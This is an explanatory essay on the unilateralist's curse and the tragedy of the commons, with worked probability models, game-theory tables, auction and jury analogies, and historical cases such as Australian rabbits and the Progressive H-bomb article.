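# The unilateralist's curse and the tragedy of the commons: how groups fail to restrain risky action under uncertainty

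## Two ways individual choices can harm a group

The unilateralist's curse and the tragedy of the commons are two ways a group can make itself worse off. Each actor in the group is a person, firm, laboratory or state that makes its own decisions. In the unilateralist's curse, several well-meaning actors each judge whether an initiative, meaning an action that affects the whole group, would do good. Its effects are uncertain and any one actor can launch it, so it goes ahead even if only the most optimistic actor favours it. In the tragedy of the commons, each actor keeps the gain from using a shared resource but bears only part of the harm, so each uses too much.

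The commons argument goes back to William Forster Lloyd (1833), in *Two Lectures on the Checks to Population*, and the ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968) named it in *Tragedy of the Commons*. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) named the unilateralist's curse in an Oxford working paper, *The Unilateralist’s Curse*. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) published the journal version as *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

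### Five laboratories and ten herders

Suppose that five laboratories have each discovered how to make a common virus spread more easily. Publishing the method would help people who develop vaccines, but it would also help anyone who wanted a weapon. Each laboratory wants only what is best for the public. The true value of publishing, benefits minus harms, is −1, but no laboratory can observe that number, so each makes its own estimate. The five estimates are −2.1, −1.6, −1.2, −0.4 and +0.3, which average −1. The four laboratories with negative estimates keep quiet, but the fifth publishes, and the method becomes available to everyone despite the others' restraint.

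Bostrom and colleagues open with a similar case, in which scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne variant of the virus. Most of them think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference. A unilateralist situation is one in which any single member of a group can launch an initiative, or any single member can block it, whatever the others do. The unilateralist's curse is the excess of harmful initiatives that arises when each member acts on their own estimate of the common good. The curse requires neither selfishness nor biased judgement. In the model, members underestimate an initiative's value as often as they overestimate it, and the group leans towards action only because the member with the highest estimate decides whether it goes ahead.

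Suppose ten herders share a pasture that already feeds as many cattle as it can. One more cow earns its owner 1, but the grass it eats leaves the animals thinner, which costs each of the ten herders 0.2, or 2 in all. The owner comes out 0.8 ahead while the other nine lose 1.8 between them, so the group is 1 worse off. Every herder works this out correctly and adds a cow. Each then gains 1 from their own cow and loses 0.2 for each of the ten cows added, which leaves each herder 1 worse off than before.

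(In Hardin's own version the herder gains nearly +1 and bears a fraction of −1. Read literally, those figures leave the group about even. For the extra cow to make the herders poorer, the total loss has to exceed the gain, which is why the loss here is 2.)

The two cases differ in what would prevent the harm. If the five laboratories knew the true value of publishing, none of them would publish. Full knowledge of the pasture would not stop the herders from adding cattle, because they were never mistaken about it. They would stop if they gave other people's losses the same weight as their own, since each herder would then weigh a loss of 2 against a gain of 1. That change would make no difference to the laboratories, because they were already weighing losses this way when one of them published.

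So better information helps the laboratories but does little for the herders. Appeals to conscience might sway a herder, but they would not change the decision of a laboratory that already means well. Real cases usually mix the two problems. For example, a laboratory may win a prize for publishing first, and a herder may misjudge how much grazing the land can support.

### Private gain without error

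Economists call the 1.8 that falls on the other nine herders an external cost, meaning the part of an action's cost that falls on people other than the actor. A sole owner of the pasture would bear the full 2 and so would not add the extra cow. With three herders, the cow owner's share drops to about 0.67, already less than the gain, and it keeps shrinking as the group grows. Lloyd had noticed this contrast between private and common land. In a passage that Econlib's *Tragedy of the Commons* quotes, he asked why the cattle on a common were "so puny and stunted" and why the common was so bare compared with the enclosed fields next to it.

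External costs also arise when actors put something into a shared resource. In Hardin's example of pollution, a factory owner releases untreated waste into a river because the owner's share of the damage is smaller than the price of treating the waste. The herders and the laboratories both harm outsiders, the latter by publishing a recipe for a dangerous virus, but they count that harm differently. The laboratories try to count all of it and get the total wrong, whereas a herder knows the total but counts only a tenth of it.

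The herders' predicament is stable as well as bad. Game theory calls such a stable outcome a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no actor could do better by changing only its own choice. The mathematician John Nash (1950) introduced the idea for games with any number of players in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games*. In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) made explicit that each player acts independently, without collaborating or communicating with the rest. Ten herders with one surplus cow each are in a Nash equilibrium, because a herder who withdrew his cow would give up 1 and save only 0.2. All ten would prefer the outcome in which nobody added a cow, but that outcome is not an equilibrium, because any one of them could then gain 0.8 by adding one.

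The smallest version of this trap is the two-player prisoner's dilemma, the best-known game in the field. Suppose an extra cow adds 3 to its owner's payoff but subtracts 2 from the payoff of each of the two herders, including the owner. In each cell below, the first number is the first herder's payoff and the second is the second herder's.

| | Second herder holds back | Second herder adds a cow |
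|---|---|---|
| **First herder holds back** | 0, 0 | −2, +1 |
| **First herder adds a cow** | +1, −2 | −1, −1 |

If the second herder holds back, the first gets +1 by adding a cow and 0 by holding back. If the second herder adds a cow, the first gets −1 by doing the same and −2 by holding back. Adding a cow is better either way, so the first herder doesn't need to guess what the second is thinking. The second herder faces the same choice, so both add a cow and end up with −1, when both could have had 0 by holding back.

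The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the general form, in which each of four payoffs must exceed the next: the temptation payoff for the only player to defect (here, to add a cow), the reward when both cooperate, the punishment when both defect, and the "sucker" payoff for the only player to cooperate. In the table these are +1, 0, −1 and −2.

The name comes from a story about two suspects in separate cells. A prosecutor tells each that a confession will set him free if the other stays silent, and each confesses. The mathematician Albert Tucker devised the story to explain the game to psychologists. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had tried out the game in early 1950 by having two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The equilibrium is for both players to defect in every round, but the colleagues sometimes cooperated.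 Nash replied that this showed little about what would be rational in a single round. Players who expect to meet again can reward and punish each other, which the table does not show.

A real pasture also differs somewhat from a scaled-up version of the table. It can support some cattle without noticeable damage, so the herders' total income is highest when some animals are grazing. The temptation to graze also grows when others hold back, because the grass is then better. For these reasons, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes the commons as only a "mild" many-person prisoner's dilemma. A rule strict enough to remove every temptation to graze may therefore reduce grazing below the level that is best for the herders.

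All five laboratories want the same thing, and every possible outcome is equally good or equally bad for all of them by their own standards, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma. They would agree if they knew the true value. What went wrong therefore has to be described in terms of probability.

### Error without private gain

Each laboratory acts on a noisy estimate, which equals the true value plus a random error. Bostrom and colleagues assume for most of their calculations that the error is normally distributed, meaning that it follows a bell curve. The standard deviation measures the width of the curve. About 68 per cent of errors lie within one standard deviation of the average error, and about 95 per cent lie within two. In their standard case, the standard deviation is one and the average error is zero, so overestimates are as frequent as underestimates. The errors are also independent,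 so one laboratory's error does not make another's more or less likely.

With a true value of −1, a laboratory sees a case for publishing only if its error is greater than +1, which happens about 16 per cent of the time. A single laboratory could therefore be trusted fairly safely with the secret. The risk of publication rises when several laboratories hold the secret and each draws its own error from the bell curve.

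A careful actor combines its estimate with a prior belief, which is what it thought about the initiative before it looked at the evidence. The result is its posterior belief. In one version of the model, the prior is a bell curve centred on zero and as wide as the curve of errors. The actor should then give the prior and the evidence equal weight, so its best guess is halfway between zero and its estimate. The laboratory that estimated +0.3 should therefore revise its estimate to +0.15.

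That correction is sound, but it does not help, because halving a positive estimate leaves it positive, and +0.15 is still a reason to publish. A laboratory that had begun by expecting −1 from publications of this type would arrive at −0.35 and not publish. But a prior pessimistic enough to stop the optimistic laboratory would also stop some publications that should go ahead, and the laboratory cannot tell from the evidence about this one virus which prior to hold.

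### Three ways in which choices combine

The herders and the laboratories differ in a further respect, which has to do with how separate choices add up to one result. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, drew up the scheme that fits here. His subject was public goods, meaning goods that benefit everyone in a group whether or not they helped to provide them. Economists had usually assumed that the amount available to the group, X, is the sum of what the members contribute:

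X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ

Hirshleifer described two other rules. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, X = max(x₁, …, xₙ), as when several teams look for a cure and one success is enough for everyone. The weakest-link rule counts only the smallest contribution, X = min(x₁, …, xₙ), as in a chain where each person is responsible for one link.

Hirshleifer showed that the shortfall in voluntary contributions is worse under the best-shot rule than under the sum rule, and considerably milder under the weakest-link rule. The intuition is that people wait for somebody else to find the cure, while a person who neglects his own link loses the chain along with everyone else. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested these predictions in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, using players who moved one after another, and the results strongly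 supported them.

Hirshleifer did not design his scheme for errors of judgement, but it fits the unilateralist's curse closely. The outcome in the commons follows the sum of the herders' choices, because the state of the pasture depends on the total number of cattle. A herder who misjudges how much grazing the pasture can support changes that total by a cow or two, and another herder's opposite mistake may cancel the change.

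Let x be 1 for a laboratory that publishes and 0 for one that does not. The five laboratories' choices were 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. The result is the maximum of these values, which is 1, so the four laboratories that soundly decided against publishing could not offset the one that published.

The smallest-effort rule gives the spoiler case, in which an initiative needs everyone's consent, so the most pessimistic estimate determines the outcome. Suppose all the signs in the laboratory example are reversed, so that publishing is worth +1, and publication requires unanimity. The one laboratory that now estimates the value at −0.3 blocks a publication that would have done good. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem with the sign reversed. Their examples include treaties that take effect only when every signatory has ratified them, and the United Nations Security Council, where each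 of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

Some vetoes in the UN Security Council presumably serve national interests. Others may rest on an honest judgement about the common good, and governments defend their vetoes that way. The United States, for example, said it vetoed a 2011 resolution on Israeli settlements because the text would impede peace talks. Outsiders cannot easily tell a self-interested veto from a mistaken one. Either way, a group that gives every member a veto to stop rash initiatives should expect to lose some good ones.

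Which rule applies also depends on what counts as the contribution. Publication of the virus depends on the largest effort, but secrecy about it is a weakest-link good, because it lasts only as long as the least discreet laboratory keeps quiet. Hirshleifer's result suggests that such a good may be comparatively easy to maintain among actors who agree on its worth. But the result concerns people's willingness to contribute, so it does not apply to a member who sincerely believes that the secret ought to come out, and each additional laboratory that holds the secret makes it more likely that the group has such a member.

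## How one mistaken optimist decides for everyone

The chance that a group includes a mistaken optimist depends on the number of actors, N, the true value of the initiative, V*, and how the actors' errors vary. Bostrom and colleagues write each actor's estimate as V* + d, where d is that actor's random error. F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x. They call an actor naive if it launches the initiative whenever its estimate is positive and holds back otherwise.

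### The chance that somebody launches

Take a harmful initiative, so that V* is negative. A naive actor launches it only if V* + d is above zero, which means that d must be larger than −V*. The actor therefore holds back with probability F(−V*) and launches with probability 1 − F(−V*). Because the errors are independent, the chance that all N actors hold back is F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times. In every other case at least one of them launches, so the chance of a launch is

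P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

For the five laboratories, V* is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, which makes F(1) equal to 0.8413. One laboratory on its own would publish 15.9 per cent of the time. With four laboratories the figure is 49.9 per cent, and with five it is 57.8 per cent. (Bostrom and colleagues put the point where the risk passes 50 per cent at four actors. The arithmetic leaves four just short of it.)

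Each extra laboratory multiplies the chance that nobody launches by 0.8413, so a launch becomes nearly certain in a large enough group. Bostrom and colleagues prove this for any distribution of errors, unless errors have a maximum size and the initiative is so harmful that even the largest error would not make it look worthwhile. That exception does not apply to a bell curve, which has no maximum. In one of their hypothetical cases, any of twenty nations can cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols, and nineteen decide against it. If the true value were −1, at least one of the twenty would go ahead 96.8 per cent of the time. Even at −1.8, where a nation acting alone would wrongly go ahead less than 4 per cent of the time, at least one of the twenty would do so about half the time.

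The same errors do very little damage when the initiative is good. If publishing is worth +1, each laboratory wrongly judges it harmful 15.9 per cent of the time and does not publish. But the public loses the benefit only if all five make that mistake, which happens about once in 10,000 cases. The group therefore almost never misses a good initiative but often launches a bad one, even though each laboratory is equally likely to err in either direction.

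Adding laboratories can help, because one may launch a good initiative that the others wrongly reject. Suppose that half of all initiatives are worth +1 and the other half −1. A second laboratory cuts the share of good initiatives that nobody launches from 15.9 to 2.5 per cent, but raises the share of harmful ones that somebody launches from 15.9 to 29.2 per cent, so the gain and loss cancel exactly. From the third laboratory onwards, each addition makes the group worse off because few good initiatives remain unlaunched.

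A naive group's expected loss, which is the harm an initiative would do multiplied by the chance of a launch, is greatest when the initiative is about as bad as a typical error is large. For five laboratories, the expected loss peaks at about 0.58 when V* is close to −1. They would launch an initiative worth −0.1 about 95 per cent of the time, but little harm would follow. They would launch one worth −3 less than 1 per cent of the time.

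All of this holds for unselfish actors whose errors average zero. If every laboratory instead leant towards optimism by 0.5, a single laboratory would publish 31 per cent of the time, and at least one of five would publish 84 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat the added risk from a shared bias as separate from the curse, since it would affect a lone actor too. If every laboratory leant towards pessimism by the same amount, the figures would be 7 per cent and 29 per cent. The curse might then usefully offset some excess caution, though Bostrom and colleagues suspect such situations are rare.

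### The highest estimate and the majority verdict

Adding people to a group often improves its judgement. The French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet gave the classic statement of this in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets it out in modern form. A group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If the members vote independently and each has the same chance of being right, above one half, then the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

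Bostrom and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse the obverse of this theorem. They describe the theorem loosely as a result about the average estimate. It concerns majority votes, but averages also become more accurate as groups grow. The five laboratories meet Condorcet's conditions, because each is right about the sign of V* 84.1 per cent of the time. The table shows how groups of different sizes judge an initiative worth −1.

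| Actors | At least one favours launching | A majority favours launching | Highest estimate, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | −1.00 |
| 3 | 40.4% | 6.8% | −0.15 |
| 5 | 57.8% | 3.1% | +0.16 |
| 9 | 78.9% | 0.7% | +0.49 |
| 15 | 92.5% | 0.1% | +0.74 |

A group of fifteen therefore behaves far worse than a single actor, even though it has far more information. Each additional estimate helps the majority outvote mistakes, but it also adds another chance of an extreme overestimate, which is enough to decide the outcome when anyone can act alone. With five actors, the highest estimate of a harmful initiative's value is already positive on average.

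The harm from a mistaken launch depends on whether anyone can undo it. Bostrom and colleagues expect the problem to be milder when an initiative is reversible. Even then, the group wastes resources undoing mistakes, some of the harm may occur before anyone notices it, and actors who disagree may keep reversing each other's work.

Their model assumes that each actor decides only once, so it leaves out a further imbalance when a launch is irreversible. A laboratory that kept quiet this year can still publish next year, but one that published cannot undo it. If all five laboratories made new estimates in the second year, with independent errors, the total risk would be 82.2 per cent, the same as for ten laboratories deciding once. Real errors tend to persist, so the true increase would be smaller.

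According to Bostrom and colleagues, the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could set off an explosive chain reaction, and he vowed to tell no one. When war broke out, he judged that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which triggered the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project, but by then he could not take the information back.

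### The winner's curse

Economists call a similar problem in auctions the winner's curse. Suppose several oil companies bid for the right to drill on a tract of land that is worth the same to all of them. Even if their estimates are right on average, the company with the highest estimate tends to win, and it has probably estimated too high. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) credits the idea to Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, who described it in 1971. Bostrom and colleagues present the unilateralist's curse as its moral counterpart.

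The effect is easy to produce. In an experiment that Thaler recounts, Max Bazerman and William Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other small objects to business students at Boston University. Each jar was worth $8. Across 48 auctions, the students were pessimistic as a group, with an average estimate of only $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01, so winners lost about $2 on average. The model predicts much the same result for a pessimistic group that is large enough.

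Group size matters in auctions too. John Kagel and Dan Levin gave each bidder a noisy signal of an object's value and varied the number of bidders. Groups of three to five made money, about 65 per cent of what they would have earned if everyone had bid in equilibrium. Groups of six or seven lost 88 cents per auction, whereas equilibrium bidding would have earned them $4.68. Bidders in such an auction should be more cautious when the group is larger, but the subjects bid more aggressively. In a related experiment, managers from construction firms, who bid for contracts at work, did no better than students.

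Evidence from real auctions is harder to interpret. One analysis of 1,223 oil and gas leases in the Gulf of Mexico found an average loss of $192,128 per lease. A second analysis of the same sales, by Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau, found profits under different assumptions about prices and interest rates. Even so, 12 of the 18 main bidders would have earned more by scaling down all their bids. In a book excerpt in Fortune (2025), Thaler still counts the winner's curse among the first laboratory anomalies to reappear when experts made professional decisions at high stakes.

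Thaler distinguishes an auction winner who loses money from one who merely gains less than expected, and the second outcome can also occur here. If an initiative is worth +1, the highest of five estimates averages about 2.16, so the most optimistic laboratory will usually find that the benefits fall well short of what it expected, even though it was right to publish.

Auctions are good evidence that the highest of many estimates tends to be too high, and that people do not instinctively correct for this. They are weaker evidence about well-meaning actors, because bidders want a profit and pay for their own mistakes. A laboratory that wrongly decides to publish shares the loss with everyone else and may never learn how large it was. An auction with willing bidders also always has a winner, whereas nobody launches an initiative if every estimate of its value is negative.

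### When everyone must agree

The same arithmetic applies to the spoiler case, where publishing is worth +1 but needs the consent of all five laboratories. Each laboratory correctly judges the value to be positive with probability 0.8413, so all five do so with probability 0.8413^5, or 42.2 per cent. The other 57.8 per cent of the time, at least one laboratory blocks a beneficial publication. A harmful publication worth −1 would go ahead only if all five mistakenly judged its value to be positive, which has the same one in 10,000 chance as before.

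Bostrom and colleagues use the Norse myth of Baldr to illustrate how one individual can decide for everyone. The goddess of the underworld promised to release Baldr if everything in the world wept for him. Everything did except one giantess, so he remained in the underworld.

The Security Council has five permanent members, the same as the number of laboratories. In the Council's early years, the Soviet Union often used its veto to keep new members out of the United Nations. Russia and China have since blocked resolutions on the war in Syria. The model covers only honest misjudgements of the common good, and Bostrom and colleagues presume that some vetoes reflect national interests instead, so the 57.8 per cent figure does not predict how often the Council rejects good resolutions.

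### Correlated, unequal and uncounted actors

The 57.8 per cent figure depends on the errors being independent, which is the least realistic assumption in the model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against assuming independence just because people do not influence one another. Two judges who never speak to each other may still make the same mistake because they heard the same misleading witness, learnt the same methods or sat in the same overheated room. Researchers at five laboratories studying the same virus will have read many of the same papers, so their errors may also be correlated.

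Suppose that half of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) in each laboratory's error comes from a source that all five share. The chance that at least one publishes then falls from 57.8 to about 41 per cent. If the shared source accounts for four fifths of the variance, the chance is about 30 per cent. If the errors are identical, the five laboratories always reach the same decision, so the chance is 15.9 per cent, the same as for a single laboratory.

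Correlated errors make Condorcet's majority less reliable, because it depends on some members being right when others are wrong. In a unilateralist situation, they lower the risk of a harmful launch. Counting laboratories therefore tends to overstate that risk, which depends on how many separate judgements the group contains. But correlation also makes the group miss more opportunities. Five laboratories with identical errors fail to publish something worth +1 in 15.9 per cent of cases, compared with one in 10,000 when their errors are independent. Correlation also affects how far an actor should adjust for the curse. In the discussion of *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that the calculations for rational actors fail if the noise in their private information is not independent.

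Actors also differ in how well they judge. Suppose the true value is again −1, and four careful laboratories have errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, while a fifth, careless one has errors with a standard deviation of 2. At least one of the four careful laboratories would publish 8.8 per cent of the time. Adding the careless one raises the chance that someone publishes to 36.9 per cent, and it is among those publishing in about five out of six of these cases. When each laboratory can act alone, the one with the worst judgement therefore has most of the influence. A careless member can also harm a majority vote, but the others can outvote it, whereas they cannot stop it from publishing alone.

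Finally, calculating the risk requires a value for N, which the people involved often do not know. Rotblat correctly assumed that scientists elsewhere were running similar experiments, but he did not know how many. Not knowing N does not change what naive actors do, because they consult only their own estimates, but it makes the danger harder to calculate. Suppose that a laboratory thinks it equally likely that it alone has made the discovery and that it is one of nine that have. The average number of laboratories is five, but the risk is the average of 15.9 and 78.9 per cent, which is 47.4 per cent, rather than the 57.8 per cent for five laboratories. Bostrom and colleagues note that a fuller model could include an uncertain N, different prior beliefs and shared information, though it would be far more complex.

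### Rabbits and the hydrogen bomb

Historical cases can show that one actor's decision sometimes binds everyone, but it is much harder to show that the unilateralist's curse explains the decision. Bostrom and colleagues use the case of Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who imported a dozen or two European rabbits from England to Australia in 1859. He reportedly said that the "introduction of a few rabbits could do little harm", and he looked forward to some hunting. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Their descendants still cost Australian agriculture more than A$200 million a year and affect 322 threatened species, according to *The impact of integrating rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus (K5) release*.

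Genetic evidence supports the claim that a single release was enough. Some researchers had argued that the invasive rabbits came from several independent introductions, but they had not sampled the ancestral populations in Europe, according to the University of Cambridge's *DNA profiling solves Australia rabbit plague puzzle*. Joel Alves and his colleagues did, and in *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia* they traced the invasion to Austin's shipment.

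The same research makes the case a poorer example of the curse, because many people had introduced rabbits before Austin. Bostrom and colleagues' statement that many people were in a position to do so wrongly suggests that the others had held back. Five rabbits arrived with the first British fleet in 1788, and at least 90 more importations followed over the next 70 years, the broadcaster KVIA reported. The earlier animals were domestic breeds, which spread only locally according to *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses*, whereas Austin's came from wild stock. His release decided the outcome because his rabbits were better at surviving, and there is no evidence that he was more optimistic than the other importers. He also wanted something to shoot, so he was not acting only for the common good.

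The other case concerns the hydrogen bomb. Bostrom and colleagues write that in the late 1970s perhaps four governments knew how the bomb worked, and all had kept it secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, believed that this secrecy let a small security elite set nuclear policy without public scrutiny. They accepted that an article on the mechanism might help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa build a bomb, but thought the benefits of undermining secrecy were greater. Howard Morland drafted the article in February 1979 and later described it as a challenge to the justification and usefulness of nuclear secrecy.

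The government went to court, and on 9 March, after hearing both sides, the court temporarily barred publication (Warren 1979, *United States v. Progressive, Inc*). An injunction followed, but the government eventually dropped the case, and the article appeared that November (Today in Civil Liberties History, *The Secret That Exploded*). For some months, then, *The Progressive* was not in a unilateralist situation, because a judge could stop it from publishing.

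This case looks closer to the model than the rabbit case does, since the magazine's staff weighed the public good and went against the judgement of others who held the secret. But the governments that kept quiet had strategic reasons to do so, so their silence is weak evidence of what they thought best for the world. No one knows whether V* is positive or negative, either. Bostrom and colleagues say it is perhaps too soon to judge whether publication was a mistake, and the case is an example of the curse only if it was.

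The witnesses in the case also disagreed about the likely harm. Morland had worked from unclassified sources, and according to EBSCO's summary of the case, experts on both sides accepted that his information was accurate. Government witnesses thought it could help others to build a fusion bomb, while defence witnesses replied that scientists already knew it. In one affidavit in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, a witness said that a person with an unexceptional knowledge of physics could work out the basic principles from public information. If that was right, N was far larger than four governments and a magazine, and somebody would probably have published the mechanism sooner or later. The article would also have revealed very little, so V* would have been much closer to zero than the government feared.

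## What an actor should infer from being the only one willing to act

The laboratory that estimated +0.3 could have used one more piece of evidence without speaking to anyone. Its decision changes the outcome only if the other four keep quiet, since the method becomes public as soon as any laboratory publishes. It should therefore estimate the value of publishing assuming that the other four have kept quiet. If they are naive actors who want the best for the public, their silence means that all four have negative estimates.

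An actor is decisive when its choice changes the outcome, given what everyone else does. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that each actor value the initiative as if it knew that it was decisive. They take the idea from auctions, where a rational bidder offers less than its own estimate. It bids what it would expect the object to be worth if it learned that it had won, since winning would mean that everyone else had valued the object less. Economists call this bid shading.

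The correction can be large. Suppose, as before, that the prior is a bell curve centred on zero and as wide as the curve of errors, and that the fifth laboratory's best guess from its own evidence is +0.15. If there were only one other laboratory and its estimate were negative, the best guess would fall to −0.21. With four others, all holding negative estimates, it falls to −0.72, not far from the true value of −1. The fifth laboratory can make this correction without seeing the other estimates, because its decision matters only if they are all negative.

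The same reasoning applies in reverse to the spoiler case. A government about to cast the only veto should ask why every other member was ready to consent, because its veto changes the outcome only if they were.

### How high to set the bar

If every laboratory reasons this way, silence no longer implies an unfavourable estimate, because a laboratory that publishes only on very favourable evidence may keep quiet when its estimate is mildly favourable. The actors therefore need a rule that still makes sense when everyone follows it. Bostrom and colleagues look for a threshold that each actor's estimate must exceed before it launches the initiative, which for a naive actor is zero. They find that the best threshold is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four when the prior and the errors are both normally distributed with standard deviation 1.

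To derive the two-actor figure, call the laboratories A and B, and suppose that A's estimate equals the threshold T. If T is the best threshold, A must be indifferent between publishing and keeping quiet. If publishing still looked worthwhile at that point, both laboratories should lower the threshold, and if it looked harmful, they should raise it. The expected value of publishing must therefore be zero, given that A's estimate equals T and B's is below T.

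Given only A's estimate, the true value follows a bell curve with mean T/2 and variance 1/2. B's estimate equals the true value plus an error with variance 1, so A should expect B's estimate to follow a bell curve with the same mean and variance 3/2. The chance that B's estimate is below T is then Φ(T/√6), where Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve is less than x.

If B's silence carried no information, publishing would still be worth T/2 to A, and this would matter with probability Φ(T/√6). But B is more likely to keep quiet when the true value is low. That lowers the expected value by (1/√6)·φ(T/√6), where φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x. A is indifferent when the two amounts balance:

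(T/2)·Φ(T/√6) = (1/√6)·φ(T/√6)

At T = 0, the left side is zero and the right side is about 0.163, so a naive actor's threshold is too low. The two sides are equal at T = 0.54, where both are about 0.159.

The rule improves the pair's results modestly. Averaged over good and bad initiatives, two naive laboratories gain 0.282 per initiative, the same as one laboratory would gain alone. With the threshold at 0.54 they gain 0.308, and pooling their estimates would raise the gain to 0.326.

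For five laboratories, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 1.13. The laboratory with an estimate of +0.3 is well below it, so it does not publish. If publishing is worth −1, the threshold lowers the chance that at least one of the five publishes from 57.8 per cent to about 8 per cent. But the group also fails to publish about 5 per cent of the time when publishing is worth +1, which a naive group would almost never do.

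No laboratory has a reason to depart from the best common rule if the others follow it. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist’s Curse*, proved this for actors who want the same thing, expect the same kinds of evidence and cannot communicate. If one actor could improve the result by changing its behaviour slightly, the same small change by all n identical actors would improve it about n times as much. The original rule would then not have been the best common rule.

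To make this calculation, however, each actor has to know how many others there are, how large their errors tend to be and what the prior is. Each must also be confident that the errors are independent and that everyone else is using the same threshold. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually manage this, because their ability to calculate is limited and the value of a real initiative seldom comes as a single number.

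### When the evidence is only yes or no

The logic is easier to follow when each actor receives a simple favourable or unfavourable signal. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) models juries this way. Under a unanimity rule, any juror can block a conviction, so a vote to acquit matters only if every other juror votes to convict. In that case, a juror whose own impression favours innocence has reason to think that the others saw evidence of guilt, and may vote to convict too. Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed that unanimity can therefore produce many wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, and that a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent defendant.

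This result depends on the assumption that jurors cannot communicate. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* responds with models that allow for communication and mistrials.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* applies the jury model to scientists who must decide whether to publish a risky paper. Publication is equally likely to be good or bad. Each scientist receives an independent private signal that is correct with probability p. In the simplest version, publishing a bad paper is as bad as suppressing a good one.

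Take five laboratories with signals that are correct 75 per cent of the time, and suppose that each publishes whenever its signal is favourable. A favourable signal alone makes the odds 3 to 1 that publication is good. But a laboratory is decisive only if the other four received unfavourable signals, and each of those multiplies the odds by 1/3. The odds become 1 to 27, so the chance that publication is good is 3.6 per cent. For n actors in general it is

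1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^(n−2))

which is below one half whenever there are at least three actors and the signals are better than a coin toss. A rational laboratory that expects the others to follow their signals should therefore ignore its own favourable signal and keep quiet. Since every laboratory can see this, it cannot be an equilibrium for all of them to act on their own signals.

Universal silence is not an equilibrium either. If no laboratory ever published, the others' silence would be certain in advance and would carry no information about the paper. A laboratory with a favourable signal would then be back to a 75 per cent chance that publication was good, so it ought to publish.

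What remains, if the laboratories all behave alike, is for each to publish only some of the time when its signal is favourable. Let x be the probability that it does so. A laboratory then publishes a good paper with probability px and a bad one with probability (1 − p)x. It will be willing to leave the matter to chance only if, given its favourable signal and the silence of the n − 1 others, the paper is as likely to be good as bad:

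p(1 − px)^(n−1) = (1 − p)(1 − (1 − p)x)^(n−1)

Write r for (p/(1 − p))^(1/(n−1)). Taking the (n − 1)th root of both sides and solving for x gives

x = (r − 1) / (rp − (1 − p))

With 15 actors and signals that are 75 per cent accurate, r is 1.082 and x is about 0.15. An actor with good news about an initiative should sit on it 85 per cent of the time. (An actor with an unfavourable signal never launches.)

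The post gives that 15 per cent figure and formulas for very large groups. The other entries in this table are calculated from the same model, again with signals that are 75 per cent accurate. The average error is the mean of the chance of launching a bad initiative and the chance of missing a good one.

| Actors | Average error if all are naive | Equilibrium chance of acting on a favourable signal | Bad initiative launched in equilibrium | Good initiative missed in equilibrium | Average error in equilibrium |
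|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 100% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 30% | 70% | 44% | 11% | 27% |
| 5 | 38% | 43% | 43% | 14% | 29% |
| 15 | 49% | 15% | 43% | 18% | 30% |
| Very many | 50% | close to 0% | 42% | 19% | 31% |

The last row comes from putting p = 0.75 into the post's limiting formulas. As the group grows, the chance that somebody launches a bad initiative approaches 1 − (1/3)^(1/2), or 42 per cent, and the chance that nobody launches a good one approaches (1/3)^(3/2), or 19 per cent. Each actor becomes more reluctant as the group grows, but the increase in the number of actors nearly offsets this.

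A group of rational actors therefore avoids the near-certain disaster that a large group of naive actors faces, but the post still calls rational unilateralists "still rather lousy". The group is less reliable than a single member deciding alone, who would be wrong 25 per cent of the time. It also still errs towards action, launching bad initiatives more than twice as often as it misses good ones.

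The balance between the two errors shifts if one is more serious than the other. Suppose launching a bad initiative is one and a half times as serious as missing a good one, so actors want to be at least 60 per cent sure that an initiative is good before they launch it. In a very large group, the chance of a bad launch then falls to 29 per cent, but the chance of missing a good initiative rises to 35 per cent.

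Armstrong's analysis raises another problem with these equilibria. When the best common rule is to act with a set probability, a single actor can change its own probability without worsening the expected result. A laboratory that published on every favourable signal would do no harm on average as long as the other 14 each published on such a signal with a probability of 15 per cent. But if all 15 published on every favourable signal, they would be naive actors again and would launch a bad initiative 99 per cent of the time.

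He also points out that it may not be best for everyone to behave identically, and the yes-or-no model supports this. Suppose everyone knows that laboratory A will follow its signal and the others will never publish. Another laboratory with a favourable signal is decisive only if A's signal was unfavourable. The two signals then cancel, so it has no reason to publish. This too is an equilibrium, and its average error is 25 per cent, the same as for a single decider. But the laboratories need a way to settle in advance which of them is A.

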